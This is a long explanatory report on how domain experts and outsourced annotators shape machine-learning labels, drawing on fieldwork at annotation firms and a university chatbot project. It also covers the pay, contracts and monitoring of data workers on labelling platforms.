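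Highlighting words was the quickest method but the least useful to the data scientists. Highlighting under topics took about as long and scored much better, but people first had to spend about 15 minutes sorting the reviews. Each of these times is based on only three to five people. In a larger test with 88 crowdworkers, those who simply highlighted words felt more successful but also more stressed than some of the other groups.

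None of the participants in these tests were domain experts. The researchers chose restaurant reviews because almost anyone can judge them, which makes the results a weak guide to law or medicine. The researchers also took the labels from the reviews' star ratings, so participants had to justify labels they hadn't chosen. If a two-star review praised the food and complained about the parking, participants had to explain why it was "negative".

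Ziva therefore gives developers more of an expert's reasoning, but the expert is still answering the developers' questions. The data scientists noticed that experts on their projects sometimes mentioned facts about the data as a whole, such as one column being mostly empty, and that Ziva had no way to capture these remarks.

### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

Language models seem to offer experts more freedom, since the models can learn from whole conversations. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at a private US university, studied from June to August 2025. Three developers were building InstructAI, a chatbot that advises instructors on their teaching. The experts were consultants at the university's teaching centre, who give that advice in person. Szymanski joined the developers'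 team for 12 weeks and observed their work for about 71 hours.

The developers first hoped to record real consultations, but dropped the idea because recording could discourage instructors and damage their trust in the centre. They staged four conversations instead. The transcripts needed a lot of cleaning, and people spoke differently from how they would type to a chatbot.

The team eventually built a simulator in which a chatbot played an instructor with a problem and the expert typed advice. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, produced more than 130 dialogues. These were too few to train the model, so the developers used them as patterns for 1,000 synthetic dialogues. They had no time to check the synthetic dialogues before training, and judged only the finished model's answers.

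The simulator gave experts far more freedom than a list of labels would, letting them give advice in their own words, respond to follow-up questions and work when they liked. But the experts said that short typed answers left out their deeper reasoning about teaching. The problems also became repetitive. One expert could manage only two or three conversations at a time and suggested speaking instead of typing, which would have been closer to a real consultation.

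Some of the loss came from leaving out real instructors. One expert explained that instructors sometimes arrive feeling vulnerable and need help that won't put their careers at risk. A simulated instructor has no career to protect, so the expert has little reason to show how to handle such a conversation. The developers also liked that typed dialogues contained fewer short answers and fillers. They may have been right for training a chatbot, but in a real consultation a short reply sometimes encourages a worried person to keep talking.

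### Who judged the chatbot

The experts also helped write the criteria for good advice, which a second language model would use to score the chatbot. The developers drafted the criteria from online guides, then held three 90-minute workshops with paid experts. Some experts found it hard to remember that they were there to judge the criteria, not the chatbot. They couldn't change the wording and immediately see new scores, so they mostly made small edits.

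The team next asked experts to rate whole conversations, but this proved too tedious. The developers, who had described themselves as "not experts in this domain", took over the rating because they believed they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. They then adjusted the instructions to the scoring model until its rankings came closer to the human rankings, which now included some of their own.

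The developers also decided which criteria mattered. If nearly all the scores on a criterion were perfect, they considered it less important and tried another. This is sensible for finding differences between two models but riskier for setting a standard, because a chatbot that respects confidentiality today may stop doing so after more training, and nobody will notice if the team has dropped that criterion.

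Most experts doubted that the chatbot could do their whole job, but one worried about "giving it all my tips and tricks". The experts were willing to contribute largely because they trusted their own university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a company. Szymanski and colleagues recommend consent forms that state how a project will use experts' contributions. They also recommend limiting reuse and possibly offering authorship to experts who shape a system. An expert who receives only hourly pay has no say if the university later sells the chatbot.

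The study shows that experts can lose control gradually, through a series of reasonable decisions to save time. It followed a single team, whose developers wanted expert advice and paid for it. It ended before the chatbot went into regular use, so it can't show whether the shortcuts made the chatbot's advice worse.

### The developers' side

Expert time is scarce. One data scientist interviewed by Park and colleagues got hardly more than an hour of it a week. At 30 seconds a record, an expert can label 120 records in that hour, so 2,000 records would take about 17 weeks. Every hour the expert spends discussing the labeling scheme delays the labels by a week. Developers may also have a client who is waiting and may still change the requirements.

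Models also need consistent data. If one doctor records ten minutes of a patient's heartbeat and another records three, an algorithm that needs ten can't use the second recording, even if the doctor had good reasons to stop. Park and colleagues note that existing algorithms could directly use only a small part of the feedback people naturally give. That argument has weakened since 2021 because language models can now turn free-text explanations into rules, as one did in He and colleagues' study of mathematics tutoring. Experts still need time to check the rules, though.

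Experts often can't foresee what a model will need. The doctors did not know why a recording had to last ten minutes, and the teaching consultants struggled to write criteria for a scoring model they had never used. Experts with full control over a labelling scheme might well design one that no model could learn.

These are good reasons to standardise the experts' tasks, but not to exclude experts from deciding what to collect and what the labels should mean. A developer can ask patrollers to record their position every five minutes and also ask them, before building anything, which attacks go unrecorded. That conversation might take an hour or two, much less time than rebuilding a model that has sent patrols to the wrong places.

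Developers can also keep experts involved after a system is in use. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) describes a system for health workers that used WhatsApp to send local experts questions that its knowledge base did not cover. The experts could learn from these questions what the developers had left out, without having to predict it. Answering questions is extra work, and a project that relies on it should pay the experts for their time.

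## How clients and managers decide what labels mean

Annotators at outsourcing firms rarely meet the people who will use their labels, whereas wildlife patrollers who thought a poaching model was wrong could tell the people who had built it. The client supplies a labelling scheme, a manager explains it, and the annotator may never learn what the labels are for. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli and colleagues traced labelling decisions through two such firms to find out who made them.

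### Inside two annotation firms

The researchers visited the firms in June and July 2019. The Buenos Aires firm employed about 200 annotators, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. The Sofia firm had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, all refugees and migrants from the Middle East. The researchers watched people work, tried some of the tasks, and collected clients' instructions and quality reports. They also interviewed managers at three larger annotation companies, in Iraq, Kenya and India, and four people at a Berlin company that buys labelled images for its software.

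Like Muller's group, they used grounded theory, which led them to one central idea, the "imposition of meaning". This happens when someone decides what a label covers and others have to apply it without having had a say.

The Berlin company was not a client of either firm, so the researchers learned about the clients mostly from managers and annotators. This gave them good evidence of how people in the firms dealt with clients' wishes, but little evidence of why a client chose particular labels.

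### The client's request

For one order, a Spanish client sent the Sofia firm photographs of damaged cars, a PDF of instructions with example pictures, and labelling software made for the job. Annotators picked the damaged part, such as a door or a tyre, from a list, then outlined the damage and classified its type and severity. The client had chosen all these options before the annotators started work.

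Eva, the firm's founder, believed the photographs were for an insurance app that would assess damage automatically. Ali, an annotator who ran the project day to day, did not know what they were for and had not asked. Not knowing the purpose makes it hard to notice a flaw in the labeling scheme. For example, the labels may need to separate scratched paint from bent metal if the app estimates repair costs, but perhaps not if it is only used to decide whether to send an inspector.

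Managers sometimes help write the instructions. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) returned to the Buenos Aires firm and also studied three online platforms used by workers in Venezuela. ("Dispositif" is Michel Foucault's term for a network of texts, habits and tools that shapes what people do.) They found that the firm's most important client, a large e-commerce company, drafted its instructions together with project managers and team leaders. The managers then answered the annotators' questions about the finished document. This client had been sending the firm work for four years, so the arrangement is probably weak evidence of what a new client would accept.

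The company that orders the labels may have a client of its own. Dean, an engineer at the Berlin company, said his team started from what its client wanted and turned this "business requirement" into a list of labels. So the person who first decided that a distinction mattered may be two companies away from the annotator.

Developers of language models use intermediaries too. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies build these models, quotes a 2024 statement by Anthropic that data work platforms are "responsible for engaging and managing data workers" on its projects. The work includes choosing the better of a model's answers. A worker who finds the criteria for "better" confusing would presumably have to ask the platform first.

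### The briefing and the written rules

Eva explained the car project in English, and Ali translated for annotators who knew little English. The annotators each tried the task in the office while Ali walked around, answered questions and kept saying how easy it was. Once they were working from home, they sent Ali questions on a chat channel. Ali called them back to the office if their outlines were poor or their labels inconsistent.

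Eva called these sessions "alignment meetings". In the Thomson Reuters workflow, experts also meet after a trial round to discuss their differences, but the team then updates its guidelines. The Sofia meetings were meant to align the annotators' understanding with existing guidelines. Eva and Ali could decide how to explain a vague instruction, which gave them some influence over its meaning. The annotators could ask what it meant but had no part in rewriting it.

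The software also often prevents workers from changing the labels. Miceli and Posada describe drop-down menus that contain every permitted label. In some commercial tools, the project's owner can allow annotators to add labels, but owners seldom did so at the Buenos Aires firm. None of the three platforms let workers change a label or suggest a new one.

Miceli and Posada collected 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews. Some of the interviews also appear in the 2020 study, so the two studies do not count as fully independent evidence. The documents add something the earlier fieldwork mostly lacked, which is the wording of the rules. Several labels made sense only from the client's position:

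- "Mail truck" had examples only of vehicles belonging to the United States Postal Service, and "foreign language" meant any language except English.
- A task on faces offered the labels White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous. For many of the Latin American workers, this way of dividing people made no sense.
- Workers for a social media company had to decide whether a post was "building awareness". The company counted posts that promoted a brand or product and excluded personal and political ones.
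- A task on faces defined "Other" as a box with no face in it, so anyone with a face had to be male or female.

The "building awareness" label shows why a client may reasonably want its own definition. If the company wants to find posts that work as advertisements, a worker who includes a post about a political campaign gives it the wrong data. The label's name is misleading, but the instructions define it, and a clearer name would solve most of the problem. The racial labels are harder to defend, because software may later apply them to people who would describe themselves differently.

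Clients sometimes revised their rules. In a task on street scenes, the client first told workers to use the "pedestrian" label for people sitting on the ground or a bench. A later update added the label "pedestrian lying down" for people lying on benches and for those sitting or lying on the ground. The first version did not cover people who sleep in the street. A worker could easily have spotted this, but the platforms generally gave workers no way to send feedback to the client. One of the three platforms let workers comment when they assessed an algorithm's output.

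### A doubtful case

Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, described what happens when an annotator cannot decide on a label. The annotator asks a reviewer, who asks the team leader if necessary. The leader can ask the quality department, which can ask a contact at the client's company. Each of these people can settle the question by saying what the client probably wants, but only the client can overrule all of them. Annotators also talked among themselves, but at both firms they mostly took doubts to a superior rather than settling them by discussion or by comparing labels.

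One project seemed to give the annotators more freedom. A large local company sent video from a petrol station and asked the team to count the vehicles and devise its own categories. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst watched the first hour-long video together. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. The annotators then suggested others, including pick-ups and SUVs, and the leader and the analyst approved them. The team wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category.

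Nobody outside the room had answered these questions, but the team still tried to work out how the client would answer them. Nati, the quality analyst, said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most." Several people were uneasy about not knowing what the client expected. Miceli and colleagues conclude that the annotators were asking what the client would want instead of what the video contained.

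This example is limited evidence because the project was a trial. The company had given the same job to several annotation firms and planned to hire the best, so the team had an unusually strong reason to please it. The team also could not tell from the video whether to label an SUV as a car, because that depends on how the labels will be used. A station planning its parking spaces may want different categories from one estimating fuel sales. Considering the client's needs was sensible, but the team had to guess what they were.

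Miceli and Posada describe a similar project at the same firm, perhaps the same one, in which the client wanted labels in "neutral" Spanish. The Argentine annotators could choose the categories freely, but they had to avoid their own everyday words for vehicles and argued about which words the client would find neutral.

### Quality control and delivery

Managers at both firms and at the three larger companies defined quality in much the same way, as doing what the client expects. Dean gave the buyer's view: "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." Under this definition, annotators produce good data when they follow a bad rule and bad data when they depart from it, even if the departure is an improvement.

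Reviewers could correct an annotator's label, and team leaders and quality analysts could correct the reviewers. Important clients sometimes also hired outside consultants to check the firm. Everyone checked against the same expectations, so the extra checks did not give annotators more say. Elisabeth recalled an earlier project in which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She concluded that she had been wrong, and said the correction had put the team "back on track".

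Money also limits checking. In the petrol station project, each annotator counted one kind of vehicle, which saved a lot of time but left no second count to compare with the first. Nati saw the problem and said the client would not pay for cross-checking. A client who refuses to pay for a second count can keep disagreements between annotators from appearing in the data.

On the platforms, software did most of the checking. Miceli and Posada describe three methods. The software showed a worker the same item again later to see whether the answer changed. It compared answers with labels the platform already had. It also compared different workers' answers to the same item and treated the most common one as correct.

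Gonzalo, a platform worker who labelled hateful posts, said the client would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful. Suppose 10 of 100 test posts contain such sentences, and a worker labels all 10 hateful. The worker passes the consistency check because their answers never change, but they can match at most 90% of the client's answers. Their agreement with other workers depends on what those workers have learned to do. Workers wrote guides for one another in Spanish, partly to explain badly translated instructions and partly to help everyone stay close to the majority. Once most workers follow such a guide, their agreement shows that they know the client's rule, but not that they find the sentence harmless.

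At delivery, the client can accept the labels, return them for correction or take its next order elsewhere. It can also merge two labels or use the data for another product. The annotation firm may hear about some of these decisions, but the annotators have usually moved on to another project by then.

### How a client's labels come to look natural

The Sofia firm also labelled photographs of people for a facial recognition model. A local computer vision company sent the instructions by email. Annotators drew a box around each face and marked the person as male or female. They then chose an age group, divided at ages 2, 16 and 65, and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The list had no separate label for people from the Middle East, where the annotators came from.

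A researcher told Ali that it would be hard to judge whether someone was over 65. Ali was surprised, zoomed in on the skin around a person's eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" None of the annotators had asked about this project, and Ali took this to mean it was easy. The other annotators also found the labels straightforward. When asked what would happen if they were unsure, Eva said, "we usually obey everything that they say", because the client's interpretation was usually the one that made sense.

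Miceli and colleagues explain this with the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of "symbolic power", the authority to divide up and name the social world in a way that other people accept as legitimate. He called these divisions arbitrary because they depend on the interests and values of those in authority. People who grow used to them stop seeing them as choices. For instance, a country's pension rules may set the limit at 65, but after people have seen it in enough forms and statistics, it can seem like the age at which a person really becomes old.

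The researchers find that annotators see the labels as self-evident and also take it for granted that clients and managers know best. An annotator can hold the second belief without the first, for example by disliking a label but still thinking that whoever pays has the right to choose it.

Some of what the annotators said may have simpler explanations. Most of those in Sofia gave their interviews in English, which many spoke only moderately well, and the researchers note that some simplified their answers. The founder had also proposed whom to interview. An annotator may have said the work was easy because that was a safe answer, or because they lacked the words for a longer one. Annotators and clients may also share many everyday categories, such as "bus" and "motorcycle", that nobody needs to impose.

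Bourdieu's idea is also hard to test. If annotators object to a label, a researcher can call it a struggle over meaning, and if they accept it, the researcher can say the annotators no longer notice that it was imposed. A better test would give similar groups of annotators different labeling schemes for the same faces. If each group found its own scheme obvious, that would be good evidence that instructions make labels look natural.

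The Venezuelan interviews give some support for separating the two beliefs. Gonzalo did not find the client's idea of hatred self-evident. Others thought the racial labels made no sense or were confused by American names for parts of a bathroom. They followed the rules anyway, and fear of losing work seems to explain this better than belief in the labels, since they depended on the income and could lose access to the platform. The Sofia annotators may have fit Bourdieu's description better, though they needed work too.

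### The case for a single rule

Annotators need shared rules for their labels to be useful. Suppose two annotators randomly split 1,000 photographs of dented cars. One calls any dent longer than 5 centimetres "severe", and the other starts at 15 centimetres. If 300 of the dents are between these lengths, about 150 of them will be labelled severe, depending only on which annotator received the photograph. A shared cutoff of 10 centimetres would also be arbitrary, but a model could learn it and an insurer could explain it to a customer.

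A company training self-driving cars has an even better reason to insist on its rules. Cecilia, who worked for one of the platforms, said that trainers there told workers to "think like a machine and not like a human". The trainers gave the example of a police car. If a worker labels it as an ordinary car, the software may treat it as one, with dangerous results. The trainers blamed workers too much for a possible crash, but they were right that workers should not each decide for themselves how to use the label "police car".

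Annotators can also be biased. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) discuss research by Hube and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that crowdworkers with extreme opinions can distort labels, especially when the task is to detect opinions, and who wanted methods to reduce this distortion. Their concern is fair, because a platform needs some way to overrule a worker who hates a minority and labels abuse against it as harmless.

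*Studying Up Machine Learning Data* argues that work of this kind rests on three doubtful premises: that the data have one true set of labels, that annotators have enough freedom to depart from it, and that their own judgement harms the data. The fieldwork gives good reason to doubt the second premise for outsourced workers, because the client's rules and the software greatly restrict their freedom. The rules can also contain the bias. If a rule excludes attacks on Latinos, every annotator who follows it makes the same error.

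Miceli, Posada and Yang want researchers to ask who has the power to set the rules, not only whose opinions are biased. One of their examples is Facebook's policy on "real names". In 2015, the company cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous people in North America because its algorithm did not recognise their names as real. More examples of Indigenous names might have made the algorithm more accurate, but they would not have given those users a say in what a real name is or whether Facebook needed the policy.

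All the annotators on a project can apply the same rule and still have a way to argue for changing it. Miceli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they did not consider standardisation harmful in itself, and they reported that annotators found clear instructions and short lists of labels helpful. Annotators can also have a right to object without having a right to decide. An insurer that has studied thousands of claims may know better than an annotator which dents are expensive to repair, so it could listen to the objection, explain its reasons and keep the rule.

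Objections take time, clients have deadlines, and a firm with 200 annotators could not debate every label. But one message from a worker about people lying on benches might have saved the client from revising its instructions after labelling had begun. Miceli and Posada argue that clients would benefit from more feedback. They note that the buyers they interviewed got better data from firms than from platforms, and partly credited direct contact with managers. Firms also charge more and keep the same team throughout a project, so feedback may explain only some of the difference.

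### Who has standing to object

Experts follow common rules too, but they often help write them. At Google Health, clinical specialists helped draft the guidelines, and the engineers had reason to take their objections seriously as professional judgements. Elisabeth, by contrast, had only her own reading of the instructions, and gave it up when the client disagreed.

Clients take an expert's objection seriously partly because experts know things the client does not, and partly because they are hard to replace. A radiologist who leaves a labelling project still has a job at the hospital, and the project may take months to find another radiologist. A client can move an image-labelling task from one firm to another much more easily. Experts on an internal team can also walk over to the engineer's desk to ask a question, while an annotator's question may have to pass through four people. These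 differences help explain why expert teams can sometimes improvise a new label, and why the petrol station team felt uneasy when a client invited it to do the same.

Training alone doesn't give people this position. The nurses and farmers in Sambasivan's studies had knowledge that the developers needed, but often could not change the project. Outsourced annotators also have relevant knowledge. A Venezuelan worker, for example, may recognise an insult against Latin Americans that the American client missed. The worker is arguably the expert on that question, but the platform has hired them to do piecework.

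Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) also write, in *Discipline and Label*, that annotators seldom get a chance to question the labels they apply, but they cite the 2020 fieldwork for this, so it adds little new evidence. Munir and colleagues found examples in other studies of the guessing that Nati described. Workers in poorer countries put aside their own view and tried to work out "what the requester wants" because they feared they wouldn't be paid.

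Some firms let annotators appeal. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a dataset of people's preferences between language models' answers, explains that the company Translated has procedures for contesting bad reviews, ratings and disciplinary action, and gives annotators a human representative to talk to. These procedures could protect someone whom a reviewer has marked wrong by mistake. They might not help someone like Gonzalo, whose score could be correct under the client's rule, unless annotators could also contest the rule.

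### Attempts to share the decision

Annotators need not be specialists to help define labels. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) describes four temporary workers, hired through a staffing agency, who rated how online texts supported, opposed, helped or harmed the people mentioned in them. The workers and researchers discussed difficult cases in groups and refined the definitions together, before the workers used them to rate texts on their own. A large firm might find this harder to copy, because the researchers chose the workers partly for their ability to explain their reasoning, and a group of four can easily meet to discuss cases.

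In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) tried it with many more people. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 journalists, activists and researchers from 35 countries took part in workshops and labelling. They had experience of gender-related violence or news reporting. Their task was to label good and bad practices in news articles about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The organisers wanted to find out whether software could help journalists report such killings more responsibly, and left open whether it should use AI at all.

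The organisers drafted a first scheme from published reporting guidelines. At an online workshop in English, Spanish and Portuguese, 50 participants labelled articles in small groups and criticised the scheme. The revision continued at two later workshops, one in Spanish with 31 participants and one in English with 14. The table lists some of the participants' criticisms and their outcomes.

| What participants noticed | What happened to the scheme |
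|---|---|
| Photographs also affect how readers see a killing | The organisers extended the task to images |
| Spanish-language articles used the passive to excuse the killer | The organisers added this as a bad practice |
| A Mexican article stressed that the victim was an escort and the suspect a banker | The group proposed labels for how articles describe the suspect |
| An article about a poor Cuban settlement mentioned "machete blows" | The group widened "othering", the label for portraying people as alien, to cover such details |
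| A report on a trial described the murder for paragraph after paragraph | The group proposed a label for excessive detail, separate from sensationalism |

In the Cuban example, one participant had marked the mention of the machete as sensationalism. Another, from Puerto Rico, pointed out that reporters mention some weapons more readily when the killing happens in a poor community, which encourages readers to see everyone there as violent. The first participant then changed their mind about the label. A client's written rule would have covered this point only if the client had already thought of it.

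Gao and colleagues did not expect to find one scheme for the whole world. Participants disagreed, for example, about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime. The English phrase "passionate outburst" was also translated into Spanish as *crimen pasional*, a term people have long used to excuse such killings. The organisers therefore split the later workshops by language and aimed for what they call "tactical consensus", a practical agreement that is good enough for a particular purpose and place and doesn't require members to agree on everything.

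This worked better in Spanish than in English. Most of the Spanish speakers came from Latin America, and the organisers could group them by country or region. The English speakers came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and many spoke English as a second language. They learned about one another's countries but found it hard to turn their differences into a common scheme. Gao and colleagues conclude that a shared language was not enough to give them a shared context.

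A small team could write a scheme and outsource the labelling in about a week, whereas a process built around workshops like these can take months. Only 28 people labelled articles independently after the workshops. They averaged 15.5 articles each, or about 430 readings, which is tiny by the standards of commercial datasets. Gao and colleagues argue that more participation is not always better. Taking part is a burden when the articles describe murders, so they let people choose how much to do.

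The participants already shared feminist commitments, which made agreement easier. A group of police officers, newspaper owners and victims' families might not have reached even a tactical consensus. The organisers also had no paying client with a product to launch. The study shows that annotators can improve a scheme in ways its designers had missed, but it does not compare models trained on the old and new labels or test whether a company would accept the delay.

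The organisers also kept some of their authority. They wrote the first draft, decided to separate the languages, and analysed the recordings to produce the revised schemes. Participants could object again in weekly meetings and a group chat, which is far more than the platform workers could do. But the organisers alone decided how much to pay for the independent labelling. They considered consulting the participants but decided against it, because budgets and the difficulty of sending money abroad left little that participants could change.

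## Pay, contracts and monitoring in annotation work

In commercial annotation, annotators rarely have a say in the price of their work. The client agrees on it with a platform, an outsourcing firm or a recruiter, which then decides how much to pay the annotators and which hours to pay them for. These terms can affect the labels as well as the workers, because an annotator who loses money on every difficult record has good reason to rush through it.

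### By the task, the hour or the project

Platforms often pay by the task. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who works for five of them from her home in Medellín, Colombia, earns 5 to 25 US cents per task, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP. At 10 cents a task, a worker makes $2 an hour if each task takes three minutes, or $6 if it takes one.

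Outsourcing firms more often pay by the hour. Under a contract with Google, the Hitachi subsidiary GlobalLogic employs about 1,400 "raters" to help develop Google's products. Others do similar work at GlobalLogic through staffing agencies. The Nation (2025) reported that, after the agencies took their share, these workers earned only about two thirds as much as coworkers GlobalLogic employed directly.

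Professionals such as lawyers and screenwriters usually sign on for one project at an hourly rate through a recruiter such as Mercor. Most are independent contractors, who in the United States have no legal right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or compensation for injuries at work.

Competition between suppliers keeps prices low. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes an interview with a woman who had nearly ten years' experience of data work and had recently founded her own firm. She had seen new companies quote very low rates to win projects, so firms that meant to pay fairly lost out. The paper also cites 2025 ratings by Fairwork, a project that assesses working conditions on platforms. Only 4 of the 16 platforms rated paid workers at least the local minimum wage.

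### What an hour really pays

An hourly rate can be misleading because many platforms don't pay for the time people spend looking for tasks, learning the instructions or taking qualification tests. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man called John in Brighton, England, who found work in December 2024 with Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. It offered $15 an hour, a few cents above the British minimum wage at the time. He said he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training over three months, so he earned $540 for 48 hours, or $11.25 an hour.

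John's share of unpaid time was not unusual. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2022 study of platform workers in poorer countries, who averaged 14.8 paid and 7.8 unpaid hours a week. For the United States, the best recent figures are in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers, a category that includes content moderators and people who write examples for chatbots as well as annotators. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median number of paid hours was 29 a week. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received any pay for this time.

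The table applies these patterns to a rate of $15 an hour.

| | Paid hours | Unpaid hours | Real pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| John, over three months | 36 | 12 | $11.25 |
| Average week in the 2022 study | 14.8 | 7.8 | $9.82 |
| US median week with 3 hours' waiting | 29 | 3 | $13.59 |
| US median week with 8 hours' waiting | 29 | 8 | $11.76 |

The two American rows are illustrations, since the median wage and the median week may belong to different people. Even so, three unpaid hours would be enough to bring a worker paid $15 an hour below Missouri's 2025 minimum wage of $13.75. Only 22 people in the survey had ever calculated their pay with waiting time included, and 16 of them (73%) believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period.

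Contractors had a median rate of $20.50 an hour, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees, but 56% of contractors trained without pay, compared with 10% of full-time employees. A contractor at the median rate who spent 34% of their time unpaid, as in the 2022 study, would make about $13.50 an hour. Across the whole sample, 53% were not paid for taking qualification tests, and some passed a test but never got the project.

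Workers can also lose money they have already earned. About 31% of respondents said an employer or platform had suspended them, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One worker recalled that a platform closed a colleague's account when it held close to $1,000, and that the colleague got the money back two years later.

Pay is far lower in some other countries. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), which covers more than 600 people, reports average platform earnings of $58.76 a month for 12.3 hours of work a week, or about $1.10 an hour. Three quarters of the workers depended on platforms to pay their bills.

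Scale AI told AFP that its pay bands are clear and that it matches or exceeds the hourly minimum wage wherever it operates. Even if that is true of its advertised rates, people like John could still earn less than the minimum once they count their training. The claim is much harder to reconcile with AFP's report that Remotasks, another Scale subsidiary, pays about one cent for tasks that can take several hours. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier about unpaid work, and Outlier replied without answering the specific questions.

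### Who answered the American survey

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed workers at 28 companies between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mostly for food and medical care, and 22% had experienced homelessness because they could not afford housing. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. People with a grievance, or with friends in the union, were probably more likely to see it and take the time to answer. Others may have stayed away for fear of breaking a non-disclosure agreement, and some of them may have had worse jobs than the people who answered. The responses can't show how these two effects balance out. Some of the report's figures are also inconsistent.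 For example, it gives the share of contractors as 19% in one place and 23% in another.

The survey is therefore good evidence that unpaid waiting and unexplained suspensions happen at several American companies, but poor evidence of how many workers they affect. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) described poor conditions as "widespread" in American data work when it announced the results. That may be true, but a survey whose respondents were recruited this way can't establish it.

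Researchers can also recruit workers on the platforms themselves. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes research led by an academic, Ter Hoeven, whose team posted a short survey as a paid task on several European platforms. More than 5,000 people completed it. Many were highly educated but somewhat removed from the ordinary labour market, for instance because they were migrants or looked after relatives. This method reaches contented workers as well as angry ones, but it misses people whom a platform has suspended or who have given up on it.

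### Workers who study and organise their own trade

Non-disclosure agreements and fear of dismissal make it hard for outsiders to study this work. The Data Workers' Inquiry tries to get around the problem by paying workers to do the research. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Twenty-five data workers from ten countries, including Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Germany, chose their own questions and investigated their own workplaces between 2023 and 2025. Each committed 50 to 70 hours, and they produced 21 works, including reports, comics and documentaries.

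Some of these record events that a wage survey would miss. Mophat Okinyi examined what happened to Kenyan workers after Remotasks shut down thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024. Alexis Chávez wrote about people whom Mechanical Turk pays in Amazon gift cards instead of money. This ties them to one shop and is especially awkward in a country with an unstable currency.

The project required every recruit to have some involvement in organising workers, because experienced organisers know the risks of speaking out and have people who can help them. This also made workers who were satisfied with the job unlikely to take part. The project's organisers openly want the research to support workers' campaigns. Their material is useful for learning what can go wrong and how it feels to the people involved, but not for estimating how often it goes wrong.

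In Kenya, workers have formed the Data Labelers Association, which had about 800 members in October 2025. Kenya has no law on annotation work, so the association planned its own code of conduct for the major platforms. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, lists the association's main demands as better pay, better mental health care and an end to the strictest non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame. He then worked a second job posing as a sexual chatbot for customers. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and eventually stopped.

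Scale AI says it warns workers about disturbing material, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. Warnings and the option to stop are valuable, but how much they help depends on what other work is available. A worker for the outsourcing firm Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that opting out of sensitive content might mean having no tasks at all.

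Several of these sources rely on the same people. Fuentes, whose pay per task AFP reported, also made an animated film for the Data Workers' Inquiry. Asia wrote one of the Inquiry's reports, and his association is a partner of the project. So the similar accounts of hardship from AFP, Koebler and the Inquiry are not three separate confirmations.

Surveys of African workers have related problems. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) surveyed 81 people, of whom 67 were out of work at the time. Former employees can speak more freely, but they may be describing conditions that have since changed, and may judge a company more harshly after losing a job there. Seven respondents said they had worked without a contract. At the outsourcing firm Sama, 11 of the 24 whose contracts specified six to eight hours a day said they had worked more than eight. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts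 the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed Kenyan workers in December 2025 through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective, so it too reached mainly people who had chosen to join a group.

Julián Posada, a sociologist at Yale, argues in his book *Platform Extractivism*, published in October 2026, that platforms profit from economic crisis. His case study is Venezuela, whose economy collapsed as demand for training data was growing. Someone whose salary has lost most of its value may accept a few cents a task, paid in dollars, and a platform can find such people without opening an office there. Posada told Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, that he chose Venezuela after a colleague noticed an unexpected amount of web traffic from there to annotation platforms.

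The pandemic forced Posada to do his fieldwork online, starting in 2020 and 2021. This fieldwork probably overlaps with the Venezuelan interviews that he and Miceli used in their 2022 study of labelling instructions, so the book adds more explanation than new evidence about conditions in 2026. A crisis can make workers accept low pay, but it doesn't follow that the platforms caused the crisis or that the workers would have been better off without them.

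### Professionals for hire

Posada also argues that gig-style terms have begun to spread to doctors and lawyers. AI developers want examples and judgements that ordinary annotators can't provide, and recruiters compete to supply people who can. Mercor advertised contract work at $20 to $185 an hour, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Its rival Surge AI offered start-up heads and investment-firm partners up to $1,000 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions rates of $150 and above.

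The most detailed account of this market is *You Could Be Next*, a 2026 feature in The Verge by Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers. Some write a question that a user might ask a chatbot and then an ideal answer. Others write a "rubric", a checklist that defines a good answer, or use somebody else's rubric to grade a model's answers. The grade is a label, assigned using the rubric as the labelling scheme. Some projects also require experts to find a question that the model answers badly.

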